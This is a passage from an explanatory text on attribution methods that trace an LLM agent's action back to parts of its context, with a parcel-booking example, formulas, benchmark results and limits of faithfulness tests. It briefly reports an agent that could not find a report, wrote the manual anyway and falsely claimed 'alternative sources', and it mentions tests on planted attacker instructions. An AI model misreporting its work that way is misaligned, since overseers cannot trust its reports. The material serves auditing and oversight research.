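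They then tested the methods on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. Contrastive scores generally identified that word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the predicted one, which is encouraging for agents with long contexts. The benefit to people was much smaller. Ten graduate students had to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 64.0 percent with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6 percent with contrastive ones. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right only 52.3 percent of the time even with contrastive scores, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

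### Contrastive attribution on realistic tasks

GPT-2 is now very old, and these were single sentences. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the idea to failures of small open models on four standard benchmarks. One of them, GAIA2, consists of agent tasks with inputs averaging about 12,400 tokens. The researchers took the token at which a run first went wrong as the fact and a better token as the foil, then traced the difference between the two tokens' scores back to the input.

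Suitable pairs were hard to find. At least two of four language models had to agree on where the run went wrong, and a human annotator had to approve their choice. Substituting the foil had to put the run back on a correct path. The model also had to prefer the wrong token by a score difference of more than 1, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. Only 17.0 percent of the 300 GAIA2 failures met all these conditions. The highest rate was 40.7 percent, for mathematics problems.

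For most of the failures that passed screening on GAIA2 and two of the other benchmarks, the input scores alone revealed a recognisable pattern, usually that the model had given too little weight to something relevant. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote one. The word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing a comma, although it clearly did in a larger model. Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers.

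The researchers judged by eye whether a pattern explained a failure, so some of the explanations they counted as successes may only have looked plausible. Tan and colleagues have better evidence from masking the highest-scoring input tokens. Masking about two of them, on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token.

Applying this to the express booking would be harder in some ways. The correct answer can serve as the foil for a failure, but for a successful run the engineer has to take the foil from one of the baselines. An action such as a booking also usually takes several tokens, and the agent may have chosen it much earlier in its reasoning. Tan and colleagues recommend extending the method from single tokens to phrases or steps, and they used only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

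Recent work on whole agent runs looks at larger units than tokens, such as messages, memories and tool results, but it doesn't always specify a foil. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) defines its task as ranking the earlier parts of a run by their contribution to an observed behaviour. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, the auditor also supplies a question in ordinary language, because different questions about the same action may lead back to different earlier steps. The auditor could name the foil in that question. Without a foil, a ranking for the express booking would probably place the deadline near the top, since removing it cut express bookings by more than half. But the deadline explains why the agent didn't hold the parcel, so the ranking would mislead a manager who wanted to know why it didn't use the standard carrier.

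## Scoring which parts of the context drove the action

Removing the deadline and rerunning the agent showed how much that one line of the context mattered. An attribution method produces a similar measure, called an attribution score, for every part of the context. The engineer first chooses which action to explain and how to divide the context into parts, such as sentences, memories or tool results.

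*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attribution that finds text supporting a statement, as a citation does, from attribution that finds text that caused the model to write it. If a model misinterprets a fact in its context, that fact can cause it to write a sentence that nothing in the context supports. Conversely, the forecast in the parcel example supports booking express but may have had no effect on the agent, so the engineer needs the causal kind of score.

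### Removing one part at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part and measures how much less likely the action becomes:

τ_i = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s_i)

Here a is the recorded action, C is the whole context and s_i is the part. The engineer can get the token probabilities without sampling new runs, by putting the recorded action after the context and passing the text through the model's layers once (a forward pass). This gives a probability for every token in the action. If deleting the deadline lowers the probability of express from 90 to 33 percent, as the reruns suggested, the deadline scores about 1.0. A part that made express less likely gets a negative score.

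A context with n parts needs n + 1 forward passes, which takes a lot of computation when an agent's context is long. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to reduce it. Deleting a late sentence doesn't affect the computation for the text before it, so the software can store and reuse that computation. The engineer can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. In the paper's tests, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the summed effects of deleting its sentences. The engineer can also use a smaller model from the same family instead of the large one. Scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with scores from one with 70 billion.

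Combining these shortcuts made the method up to 300 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. However, all the tests involved answering questions about supplied documents, and an agent's context is more varied.

### Removing parts at random

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete many parts at once. Their software keeps or deletes each part at random, computes the probability of the recorded response, and repeats this with new random choices. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

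log[ f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ] ≈ b + w_1·v_1 + … + w_n·v_n

Here, v_i is 1 if part i stayed in and 0 if it didn't, f(v) is the resulting probability, b is a constant, and the weight w_i is the part's score. The left side converts the probability to log-odds, which suit a linear formula better because they have no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero.

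The penalty reduces the number of forward passes the method needs. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have taken 99 forward passes. The method works as long as only a few parts of the context matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in summaries and answers to questions. When they tested it on contexts where an attacker had planted instructions, the planted text got the highest score in more than 95 percent of cases. That is good evidence because the researchers knew what had caused the response, but a planted command is a much cruder influence than a weather forecast.

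### Sharing credit between parts

Scores are harder to interpret when parts of the context jointly affect the action. Suppose we vary only the forecast and the repair note, and the agent books express with the following made-up probabilities.

| | Agent needs both lines | Either line is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither line present | 5% | 5% |
| Forecast only | 5% | 90% |
| Repair note only | 5% | 90% |
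| Both lines present | 90% | 90% |
| Leave-one-out score of each line | 85 points | 0 points |
| Shapley value of each line | 42.5 points | 42.5 points |
| Interaction | +85 points | −85 points |

When either line is enough, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as though neither mattered. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. Imagine adding the parts to an empty context one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the action's probability rises when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of those rises:

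φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i, and v(S) is the action's probability when only the parts in S are present. The parts' values add up to the total rise in probability.

But the Shapley values are the same in both columns of the table, and so are the weights from a linear fit. A manager who wants to write a rule needs to know which column is right. In the first case express is for hot days when the cold store is shut, and in the second it is for any hot day and any day when the store is shut. The interaction separates the two cases. For two lines it is

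I = v(both) − v(forecast) − v(repair note) + v(neither)

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, computed interactions like this for agent tasks with eight items of context each, using all 256 subsets of the items. They found that combinations that included evidence the agent should not have used were unusually prominent on average across partial contexts, but not when the context was nearly complete. A Shapley value therefore partly describes how the agent would behave with much less context than it had.

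The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ forward passes for n parts of the context. For the five lines that is 32, but for 20 parts it is over a million. Researchers usually sample random orders instead, as *AgentSHAP* (2025) does to score the tools available to an agent. In simulations with four agents and five time steps, *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 1,000 samples typically gave scores almost identical to the exact ones (a cosine similarity above 0.99).

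### Gradients and attention

Other methods delete nothing when they score an action. Gradient saliency uses gradients, as Yin and Neubig's cheaper method does, but applies them to the action's own probability and keeps only their size:

G_i = Σ_{t in s_i} ‖∇_{x_t} log p(a | C)‖

Here x_t again represents token t, and the bars stand for the overall size of the gradient. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which works back through the layers from the output to the input. A size is never negative, so this version can't show whether a line made the agent more or less likely to book express. It also measures the effect of very small changes to a token, whereas deleting a line is a large change.

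Attention-based methods use numbers the model has already computed. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight, which sets how much information the head takes from that token. Adding up the weights for each part of the context gives a quick but unreliable score. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, this score came close to their own method on one small model and did badly on another.

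Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, improved on this by learning which heads to rely on:

score_i = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · A_ℓh(s_i)

A_ℓh(s_i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the part while the model writes the response, and θ_ℓh is a learned coefficient for that head. Learning the coefficients took 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new response took less than half the time of one forward pass, and the scores were about as good as those from a linear fit made for that response alone. An organisation that would otherwise make 32 deletions per action would make up for the initial passes after about 2,000 actions.

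The three researchers also scored sentences in a model's own written reasoning. With an agent, such a sentence might get most of the score and hide the original cue. The engineer would then have to run the method again on that sentence to find the cue.

### What access each method needs

| Method | Cost for n parts | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 forward passes | Probabilities for a chosen text |
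| Sparse linear fit | 32 or more forward passes | Probabilities for a chosen text |
| Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward passes, or fewer with sampling | Probabilities for a chosen text |
| Gradient saliency | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Model weights |
| Learned attention | About 64,000 forward passes once, then less than one per action | Model weights |

Anyone who runs an open model has all of this. A customer who gets only text from a company's interface can still use the first three methods by counting how often the action occurs across reruns instead of computing probabilities. Leave-one-out on the five lines takes 180 runs, with 30 for each shortened context and 30 for the full one. Testing all 32 combinations of lines takes 960 runs. Each run includes the agent's reasoning up to the booking.

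Liao and colleagues say the substitutes available through closed interfaces are weaker. They tried one that makes the model choose from fixed options. It separated high from low scores on GPT-4o mini but not on GPT-4o. A customer could also run a small open model as a stand-in, but Liu and colleagues tested only stand-ins from the same family as the original model.

The engineer also has to choose how much of the action to score. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compared ways of telling whether an answer came from a retrieved document or from the model's training. It rated them by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the context at the single disputed token reached 0.79, while leave-one-out and similar methods that score whole passages reached 0.59 to 0.67. A booking contains an address, a date and a reference number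 as well as the carrier's name, so it makes sense to score the name alone. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* notes that one action can contain several decisions with different origins. The forecast might explain the choice of carrier while the deadline explains the collection time, and a single ranking for the whole booking would mix them up.

### Runs in which nothing went wrong

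Most work on explaining agents looks for the step that made a run fail. *The Why Behind the Action* applies attribution to any action, whatever the outcome. To show why this is needed, it gives the example of a customer who asks about a delayed shipment and receives a refund they never requested. No error occurs and the customer may be pleased, but the agent acted on a memory that earlier refunds had received high scores. This example was not one of the runs the researchers tested.

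Their method has two stages. It first divides the run into steps, each of which is one observation or one action, and reveals them to the model in order. After each step it measures the probability of the final action a:

ψ_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i)

g_i = ψ_i − ψ_{i−1}

The gain g_i is the amount by which step i raised the log-probability of the action, and it depends heavily on the order of the steps. Suppose the agent needs both the forecast and the repair note, and reads the forecast first. With the probabilities in the earlier table, the probability of express stays at 5 percent after the forecast and jumps to 90 percent after the note, so the note gains 2.9 and the forecast gains nothing. If the agent had read them in the other order, the scores would be reversed. In either case, anyone who read only the top score would miss one of the two inputs the agent needed. The researchers deliberately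 keep the original order because later steps of a run depend on earlier ones.

The second stage scores the sentences within the steps that gained most:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C_≤i) − log p(a | C_≤i without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C_≤i)

C_≤i is the run up to and including the chosen step. Drop is the leave-one-out score and measures whether the sentence was necessary. Hold measures whether the sentence would have been sufficient by itself. The method adds the two, and the term they share cancels out:

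Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C_≤i without s)

The total therefore compares the sentence alone with the rest of the context. A cue that works only in combination with another scores poorly on the first term, because it doesn't make the action more likely by itself.

One of the test runs closely resembles the case of the parcel of medicine. A delivery agent keeps a memory of how sensitive a package is, where to leave it and the weather. Its instructions are to reconsider when the risk rises. The user confirms the delivery in normal weather, then reports a heavy rainstorm, and the agent changes the drop-off point from the front door to the garage. The step in which the agent updated its memory after that report scored highest, and the top entries within that step recorded heavy rain and a high risk level.

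From the interview checklist, this gives the cue and part of what the agent took it to mean. It doesn't give an alternative or the conditions under which the agent would have left the package at the door. The case is also easier than the express booking, because the agent already had instructions to change the location when the risk went up. The top score went to the agent's own note about the rain, so the engineer has to go back another step to reach the user's message.

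Two other runs are more revealing. In one, an agent set up to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest score went to a message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In the other, an agent couldn't find a report it had to summarise, wrote a training manual anyway and claimed to have used "alternative sources". The scores pointed to the user's request, which had described the report's main ideas. This contradicted the agent's explanation, which a reader might otherwise have believed.

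### What the annotators agreed on

To test the sentence scores, the researchers asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. Only sentences that all five marked counted as correct. Hit@1 is the share of cases in which the top-scoring sentence was one of these.

| Method | Hit@1 | Hit@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop and hold | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.81 | 0.94 |
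| ContextCite | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Gradient saliency ran out of memory on some of the long runs. The researchers scored it only on the runs it completed, so its results aren't comparable with the other methods' results.

The evidence for drop and hold is thin. It comes from eight runs, all produced by a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers constructed seven of them. The two Hit@1 values match 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. The comparison also covers only sentences within steps that the first stage selected, so it doesn't measure how often that stage selects the right step.

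The choice of reference answer is a more serious limitation. Agreement among five people shows that an explanation is plausible, but the explanation may still be unfaithful. If the discount caused the express booking but all five annotators marked the forecast, a method that correctly put the discount first would be counted as a miss. Requiring unanimity makes this worse because it favours the most obvious reasons, and an odd cue like the fishermen's fingers would never qualify.

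Other researchers have compared scores with both standards. *MaxShapley* (2025) checks its scores for retrieved sources against human annotations and separately against full Shapley values computed from the model. Liu and colleagues found that their fast approximations agreed better with human annotations than with the large model's own leave-one-out scores. A method can therefore do better by one standard than by the other. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* offers a common benchmark with annotated steps for several kinds of agent behaviour, which should at least make methods easier to compare.

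### Diagnosis from the transcript

Another approach has a second language model read the transcript instead of using the agent's probabilities. *TRACE* (2026) does this in a single call. The second model receives the whole run and the difference between what the user expected and what the agent produced, then picks the step it judges responsible. This costs a sixteenth as much as examining the steps one by one and doesn't require access to the agent's model. For an uneventful booking, the agent's typical behaviour could stand in for what the user expected.

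In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that diagnosis from transcripts suits agents better than attribution does. They had GPT-5 check transcripts from two agent benchmarks against six criteria, such as whether the agent accurately tracked the state of its task. In airline customer service tasks, GPT-5 found tracking errors in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. These percentages fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes.

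To compare this with attribution, they trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the six criteria, then computed Shapley-based scores for its predictions. The scores ranked the criteria by general importance but didn't show what had gone wrong in any particular run. This was hardly a fair test of the methods described above, because the scores explained the statistical model, and none of that model's inputs was a part of the agent's context. It is still unknown how leave-one-out or a linear fit would have done on the same runs.

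The transcript results are still useful for studying success. GPT-5 found faulty tool calls in 45 percent of the successful airline runs, compared with 32 percent of the failed ones, so good outcomes often followed a flawed process. But checking a criterion such as correct tool use identifies faults without explaining why the agent acted as it did. A second model could also give a plausible explanation of the express booking that isn't faithful.

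### Influence and permission

Even if an accurate score showed that the discount led to the booking, the manager would still have to ask whether the agent should choose how to ship medicine based on a discount. Liao and colleagues built their audit around this distinction between evidence that influences an action and evidence the agent is allowed to rely on.

The audit treats each decision within an action separately, because permission depends on the decision. In the researchers' example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice. An outdated address in its memory is irrelevant to whether to send an email, but it conflicts with the correct choice of recipient. For each decision, the researchers label an item Valid if the application's rules allow its source to settle that decision and the item supports the reference action. They label it Invalid if the rules don't give its source that authority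 and the item supports a different choice. All other audited items are Neutral. If the booking rules forbade the agent from considering discounts, the discount would be Neutral rather than Invalid for the express booking, because it favours the carrier the agent chose.

The main experiment covers both kinds of unauthorised evidence. Across 450 constructed tasks, the researchers added a statement to the context and changed only the label that marked its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing the label altered the agent's choice in 1.7 percent of cases when the statement supported the correct action, and in 5.4 percent when it supported a competing action. Marking the competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0 percent of choices and made 1.2 percent wrong. The models' choices therefore depended somewhat on the source, but competing statements still reduced support for the correct action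 even when labelled untrusted.

A correct action can hide this influence. In one task, a traveller authorised two checked bags while an old stored preference was for four, and the agent correctly entered two. It entered four when the researchers deleted the authorisation, and two again when they also deleted the old preference. Deleting only the old preference from the full context would probably not have changed the action, so an engineer who looked only at the action would have concluded that the preference didn't matter. This pattern appeared in 2.4 percent of comparisons, but the contexts were deliberately mixed, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

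Permission is partly a matter of judgement. When three outside annotators relabelled a sample of the tasks, their consensus matched the original labels 79 percent of the time. Written rules also can't cover every useful cue. The forecaster who predicted fog by counting the visible floors of a building used evidence that was not in any procedure. If the booking rules cover only cost and deadlines, an agent that takes the broken cold store into account is also using evidence outside the rules, and the organisation may do better to change the rules than to stop the agent.

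## Checking whether attribution scores are faithful

Before a manager changes a booking rule because of an attribution score, someone has to check that the score is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't check this by judging whether an explanation looks right, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Human labels, like those used to test the method in *The Why Behind the Action*, have the same problem.

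Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests of whether explanations help people use a system as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would look odd and make them suspicious of the answer. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

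*Cited but Unused* contains some evidence that people misjudge faithfulness. The researchers replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the model the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. Three annotators then read the passages and answers and judged where each answer came from. Their majority verdict differed from the test result on 20 of 116 items. In 18 of those, the model had given the false value, often while objecting to it, but most of the annotators thought it had answered from memory.

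Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will be faithful in every case, because every explanation leaves something out. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or input. For the express booking, the engineer needs to know whether the scores are accurate enough for this one action, and can test this on the agent itself.

### The standard tests

Most tests of faithfulness delete text and measure the effect. Let R be the parts with the highest scores, a the action and C the whole context:

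comprehensiveness = p(a | C) − p(a | C without R)

sufficiency = p(a | C) − p(a | R alone)

If the scores are faithful, comprehensiveness should be large, because the action depended on the parts in R. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those parts nearly reproduce the action by themselves.

Researchers often compute the first measure with log-probabilities and call it the top-k drop. On one dataset in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), deleting the three highest-scoring segments lowered the average log-likelihood of the response by 0.92 for the paper's own method, 0.88 for a Shapley-based method, 0.80 for ContextCite and 0.11 for a random baseline. The test can therefore separate useful scores from useless ones. But when the drop is small, the scores may be wrong, or another part of the context may have the same effect on the response as the deleted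 part.

The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to evaluate ContextCite, checks the scores of all the parts. The tester deletes many random sets of parts and records the action's probability after each deletion. The sum of the remaining parts' scores is the prediction for that deletion, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured probabilities. A value near 1 means that the scores put the deletions in nearly the right order, though the sizes of the predicted effects may still be wrong.

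Both tests tend to favour methods that resemble them. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four attribution methods on three models and three main datasets. ContextCite, which fits a linear formula to random deletions, had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine model-dataset combinations. In six of the nine, AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest drop from deleting one part. A high result on either test is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method and the test use nearly the same calculation.

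A randomised-model check replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the scores again. If the forecast still scores highest, the method is responding to something other than what the model learned, perhaps the length or position of the line. The check is useful for gradient and attention scores, but leave-one-out passes almost automatically because it works from the model's output. A method that passes may still give wrong scores for the trained model.

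Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related test, in which a faithful method should give the same explanation for two models that make the same decisions. The test assumes that models with the same predictions reason alike, which is doubtful. One dispatcher might avoid the depot because of the heat and another because a shipment was lost there years ago.

Trinh and colleagues make a similar assumption. They trained models on some of the material that later appeared in the context, then compared how the attribution methods ranked passages before and after training. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. They count the change as a fault in the methods, but a model that has learned a fact may really depend less on reading it in the context.

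### When either cue is enough

The engineer has already tested the deadline. Suppose the next test covers the other four lines, and each run starts before the agent reasons about carriers.

| Lines deleted | Express bookings in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Forecast | 26 |
| Repair note | 25 |
| Complaint | 27 |
| Discount | 26 |
| Forecast and repair note | 4 |

Leave-one-out detects no clear effect here. A difference of one or two bookings in 30 is well within chance, and the engineer would need about 400 runs of each context to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 27 in 30 to 25 in 30. But when the engineer deletes the forecast and the repair note together, nearly all the express bookings disappear, because either line alone was enough to prompt the booking.

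Shapley values do give both lines credit. With the rest of the context held fixed, there are only two orders to average, since each line arrives either first or second. Deleting the repair note leaves the forecast to work alone, with 25 express bookings, and deleting the forecast leaves the note alone, with 26:

φ(forecast) = ½ × [(25 − 4) + (27 − 26)] / 30 = 11/30

φ(repair note) = ½ × [(26 − 4) + (27 − 25)] / 30 = 12/30

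The two values add up to 23/30, which is the whole effect of the pair. But an agent that needed both lines could produce the same two values.

| Express bookings in 30 runs | Either line is enough | Both lines are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither line present | 4 | 4 |
| Forecast only | 25 | 4 |
| Repair note only | 26 | 5 |
| Both lines present | 27 | 27 |
| Forecast adds, arriving first / second | 21 / 1 | 0 / 22 |
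| Repair note adds, arriving first / second | 22 / 2 | 1 / 23 |
| Shapley values | 11/30 and 12/30 | 11/30 and 12/30 |

A line's effect when added first measures how sufficient it is, and its effect when added second measures how necessary it is. Averaging the two hides the difference, since the forecast's 21 and 1 average to 11, and so would 0 and 22.

The linear datamodeling score wouldn't expose the problem. Starting from 4 bookings and adding the Shapley values gives predictions of 4, 15, 16 and 27. These are in the right order for the agent that needs only one line, so the rank correlation across the four contexts is 1. For the agent that needs both lines, the correlation is still 0.95.

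The remedy is to report sufficiency and necessity separately. Trinh and colleagues measure sufficiency as the share of the full context's benefit that the top-scoring parts recover by themselves, and necessity as the share that disappears without them. For the forecast, where the benefit is 23 extra express bookings, sufficiency is 21/23, or 91 percent, and necessity is 1/23, or 4 percent. High sufficiency with low necessity means that something else in the context can have the same effect.

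*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) turns this into a rule for models that combine two inputs, such as two images. The researchers run the model on each input alone and compare those answers with its answer to both inputs together. If both match, either input was enough. If neither matches, the model needed both. By this rule, either input was enough for the express booking.

In a longer context, the engineer can measure the interaction between two lines by deleting each line separately, then both together, and subtracting the joint drop from the sum of the separate drops. For the express booking, this gives 1 + 2 − 23 = −20 bookings, so the cues are redundant. For the agent that needs both lines, it gives 22 + 23 − 23 = 22, so the cues work in combination. Any method that tests cues one at a time in an otherwise empty context will miss those that work only in combination.

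Testing every pair takes 10 joint deletions for five lines and 190 for 20 lines, and it would still miss a group of three cues that are each sufficient on their own. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CAR, a method that applies the idea to whole steps of a run. It changes a step, reruns everything after it and uses Shapley values to look for redundancy and synergy among events.

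### Redundancy in real documents

Redundant evidence is common enough to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5 percent of the questions in their main test sample, the document also stated the needed fact outside the location marked as correct. Financial reports had the most such copies.

The researchers then took questions that four models had answered correctly with a copy of the fact in the input. When they masked only the marked location, 76 to 94 percent of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they masked every known copy. For 41 to 56 percent of the answers, masking one location would have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need the fact. Each model's figures come from only 25 to 32 answers in a selected set, but the effect was large in all four.

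On the same material, ContextCite gave the marked passage about a third of its usual score when the input contained a copy, and the passage's average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The scores of all the copies added up to about the usual total. Someone who reads only the top few scores could therefore miss the most important fact in the document. Copies can also inflate a fact's credit, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), because each copy gives the method another chance to record an effect.

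Yuan and colleagues built software that finds passages stating the same fact and masks them together. On three models, this closed 78 percent of the gap between masking one location and masking all the known copies, although the detector missed about half of the pages with copies. The software would help with an agent that reads a forecast and then repeats it in its notes. It wouldn't pair the forecast with the repair note, because they are different facts that support the same booking. To find such pairs, the engineer has to think about which cues could substitute for each other, or test cues in pairs.

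Yuan and colleagues point out that if two passages contain the same fact, masking either one, or even both together, can't show which the model used. Likewise, the engineer now knows that either the forecast or the repair note would have been enough on its own, but not whether the agent relied on one or both that evening.

A low attribution score can mean that a line in the context is irrelevant, but it can also mean that the model already learned what the line says in training. An instruction to keep medicine cold might score close to zero because the model would do that anyway. Trinh and colleagues tested this with 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each accompanied by six passages. They had trained the models on the source of three passages but not on the source of the other three. When they used attribution scores to tell the two kinds apart, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, which is no better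 than guessing.

### Damaged text and arbitrary cuts

Deleting text sometimes changes an action only because the remaining text no longer makes sense. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* notes that removing the question disrupts a model's answer regardless of the evidence, so the question can receive most of the attribution. If the engineer deleted the request to book transport, the agent would book nothing, and the request would score higher than any of the five lines.

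Deleting irrelevant text of similar length shows how large this disturbance is. When Yuan and colleagues masked random lines covering the same area as the evidence, 4 to 10 percent of correct answers changed. In the parcel case, the complaint and the discount serve as a rough control, since deleting either hardly changed the bookings.

Replacing text instead of deleting it can also cause problems. In *Cited but Unused*, the largest model objected to the false values in about a quarter of the records. A model with 7 billion parameters answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the true one, with the rate rising from 4.6 percent at 2 to 5 years off to 16.3 percent at 120 to 200 years off.

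Scores also depend on how the engineer divides the context. If the forecast and the repair note arrive in one tool result and the engineer treats it as a single part, deleting it reduces bookings by 23, so it gets a very high score. If the engineer splits it into two lines, the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 2. Smaller parts are not always more informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite had a lower linear datamodeling score when they scored words instead of sentences, possibly because words depend on each other more. Scoring the same run with two different divisions is an easy check. If a paragraph scores high but none of its sentences do, the sentences are probably redundant with each other.

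### Credit for the agent's own words

Redundancy is also the cause when attribution credits an agent's own notes instead of the event that prompted them, as in the rainstorm run. If the agent writes "hot night, no cold store, so avoid the depot" before it books, that sentence repeats information from the forecast and the repair note. The sign of this problem is a top score for the agent's own text and low scores for everything the agent had read.

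*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* measures how much harder attribution becomes when other steps separate a cause from the action. Its 1,351 runs include ordinary task steps, unsafe actions and refusals, and the longest has 97 components. The paper tests leave-one-out and an incremental method similar to the first stage of the method in *The Why Behind the Action*. The table gives the share of runs in which the labelled cause scored highest.

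| Action and position of the labelled cause | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Task step, cause immediately before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task step, cause further back | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Unsafe action, cause immediately before | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Unsafe action, cause further back | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Refusal, cause immediately before | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Refusal, cause further back | 0.45 | 0.13 |

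The two perfect results are nearly automatic, because those runs had only two candidates. The row below them covers the case closest to the express booking, since both involve an ordinary task step. In that row, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in only 12 percent of runs.

Leave-one-out was also better at finding the steps that carried out an unsafe action than the steps that prepared for it. In one group of runs, its three highest-scoring components included on average 80 percent of the steps labelled as carrying out the action and 23 percent of those labelled as preparing for it.

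These figures don't directly measure faithfulness. A language model helped produce the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations. If the label is the user's request but the action depended on a tool result, a method that finds the tool result will count as wrong. The drop with distance is still a reason for caution, because it appears for both methods and all three kinds of action.

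### What a score cannot guarantee

Some limits would remain even if the engineer measured every deletion perfectly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that people usually regard as strengths. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get on its own. Shapley values have both properties.

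Suppose someone uses such scores to decide whether a small change to one input would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule they might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance of finding no effect when there is none, each taken for the model where it is lowest. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

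The proof works because the score depends partly on the baseline inputs, which may be very different from the input in question. A model's behaviour can be changed elsewhere, without changing it near that input, until the score takes any chosen value. A feature can therefore have a large effect and still score zero. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, but such values don't justify that conclusion.

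A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real tabular data and images. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, which are both complete and linear, did little better than guessing. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values. It doesn't directly apply to a line that is either present or deleted, although the two agents with equal Shapley values illustrate the same difficulty. It is more relevant to the temperature, which varies continuously. The manager may want to know whether the agent would still have booked express at 28 °C, and can't find that out from any score for the forecast line.

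Other theorems concern inputs that carry overlapping information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but proves a positive result for scores given to groups. This supports scoring the forecast and the repair note as a pair, as long as the engineer also reports what each does alone.

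Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For the express booking, the engineer could change the forecast to 28 °C, or state that the cold store is working, and see which carrier the agent books.

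## Changing the situation and running the agent again

Deleting the forecast shows what the agent books with no weather information in its context. To find out what it would have booked on a cooler evening, the engineer has to rewrite the forecast and run the agent again. This is called a counterfactual edit, in which the engineer changes the context and uses new runs to see whether the action changes. It serves the same purpose as asking "what if" questions in an interview.

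### The procedure

1. Read the transcript and some of the reruns, and list every reason that might account for the action. For the express booking, the agent may have been protecting the medicine from heat, taking advantage of the discount, avoiding another complaint, or reacting to the mention of any problem at the depot.
2. Edit one cue at a time and keep the text natural. "The depot's cold store is under repair" can become "The depot's cold store is in normal use", in the same place and format. If a stored message also mentions the repair, change that too, or the context will contradict itself.
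3. Run the agent many times on each version, starting before any reasoning about carriers, and record how often it books express.
4. Edit cues together as well as separately, because one cue can hide the effect of another.
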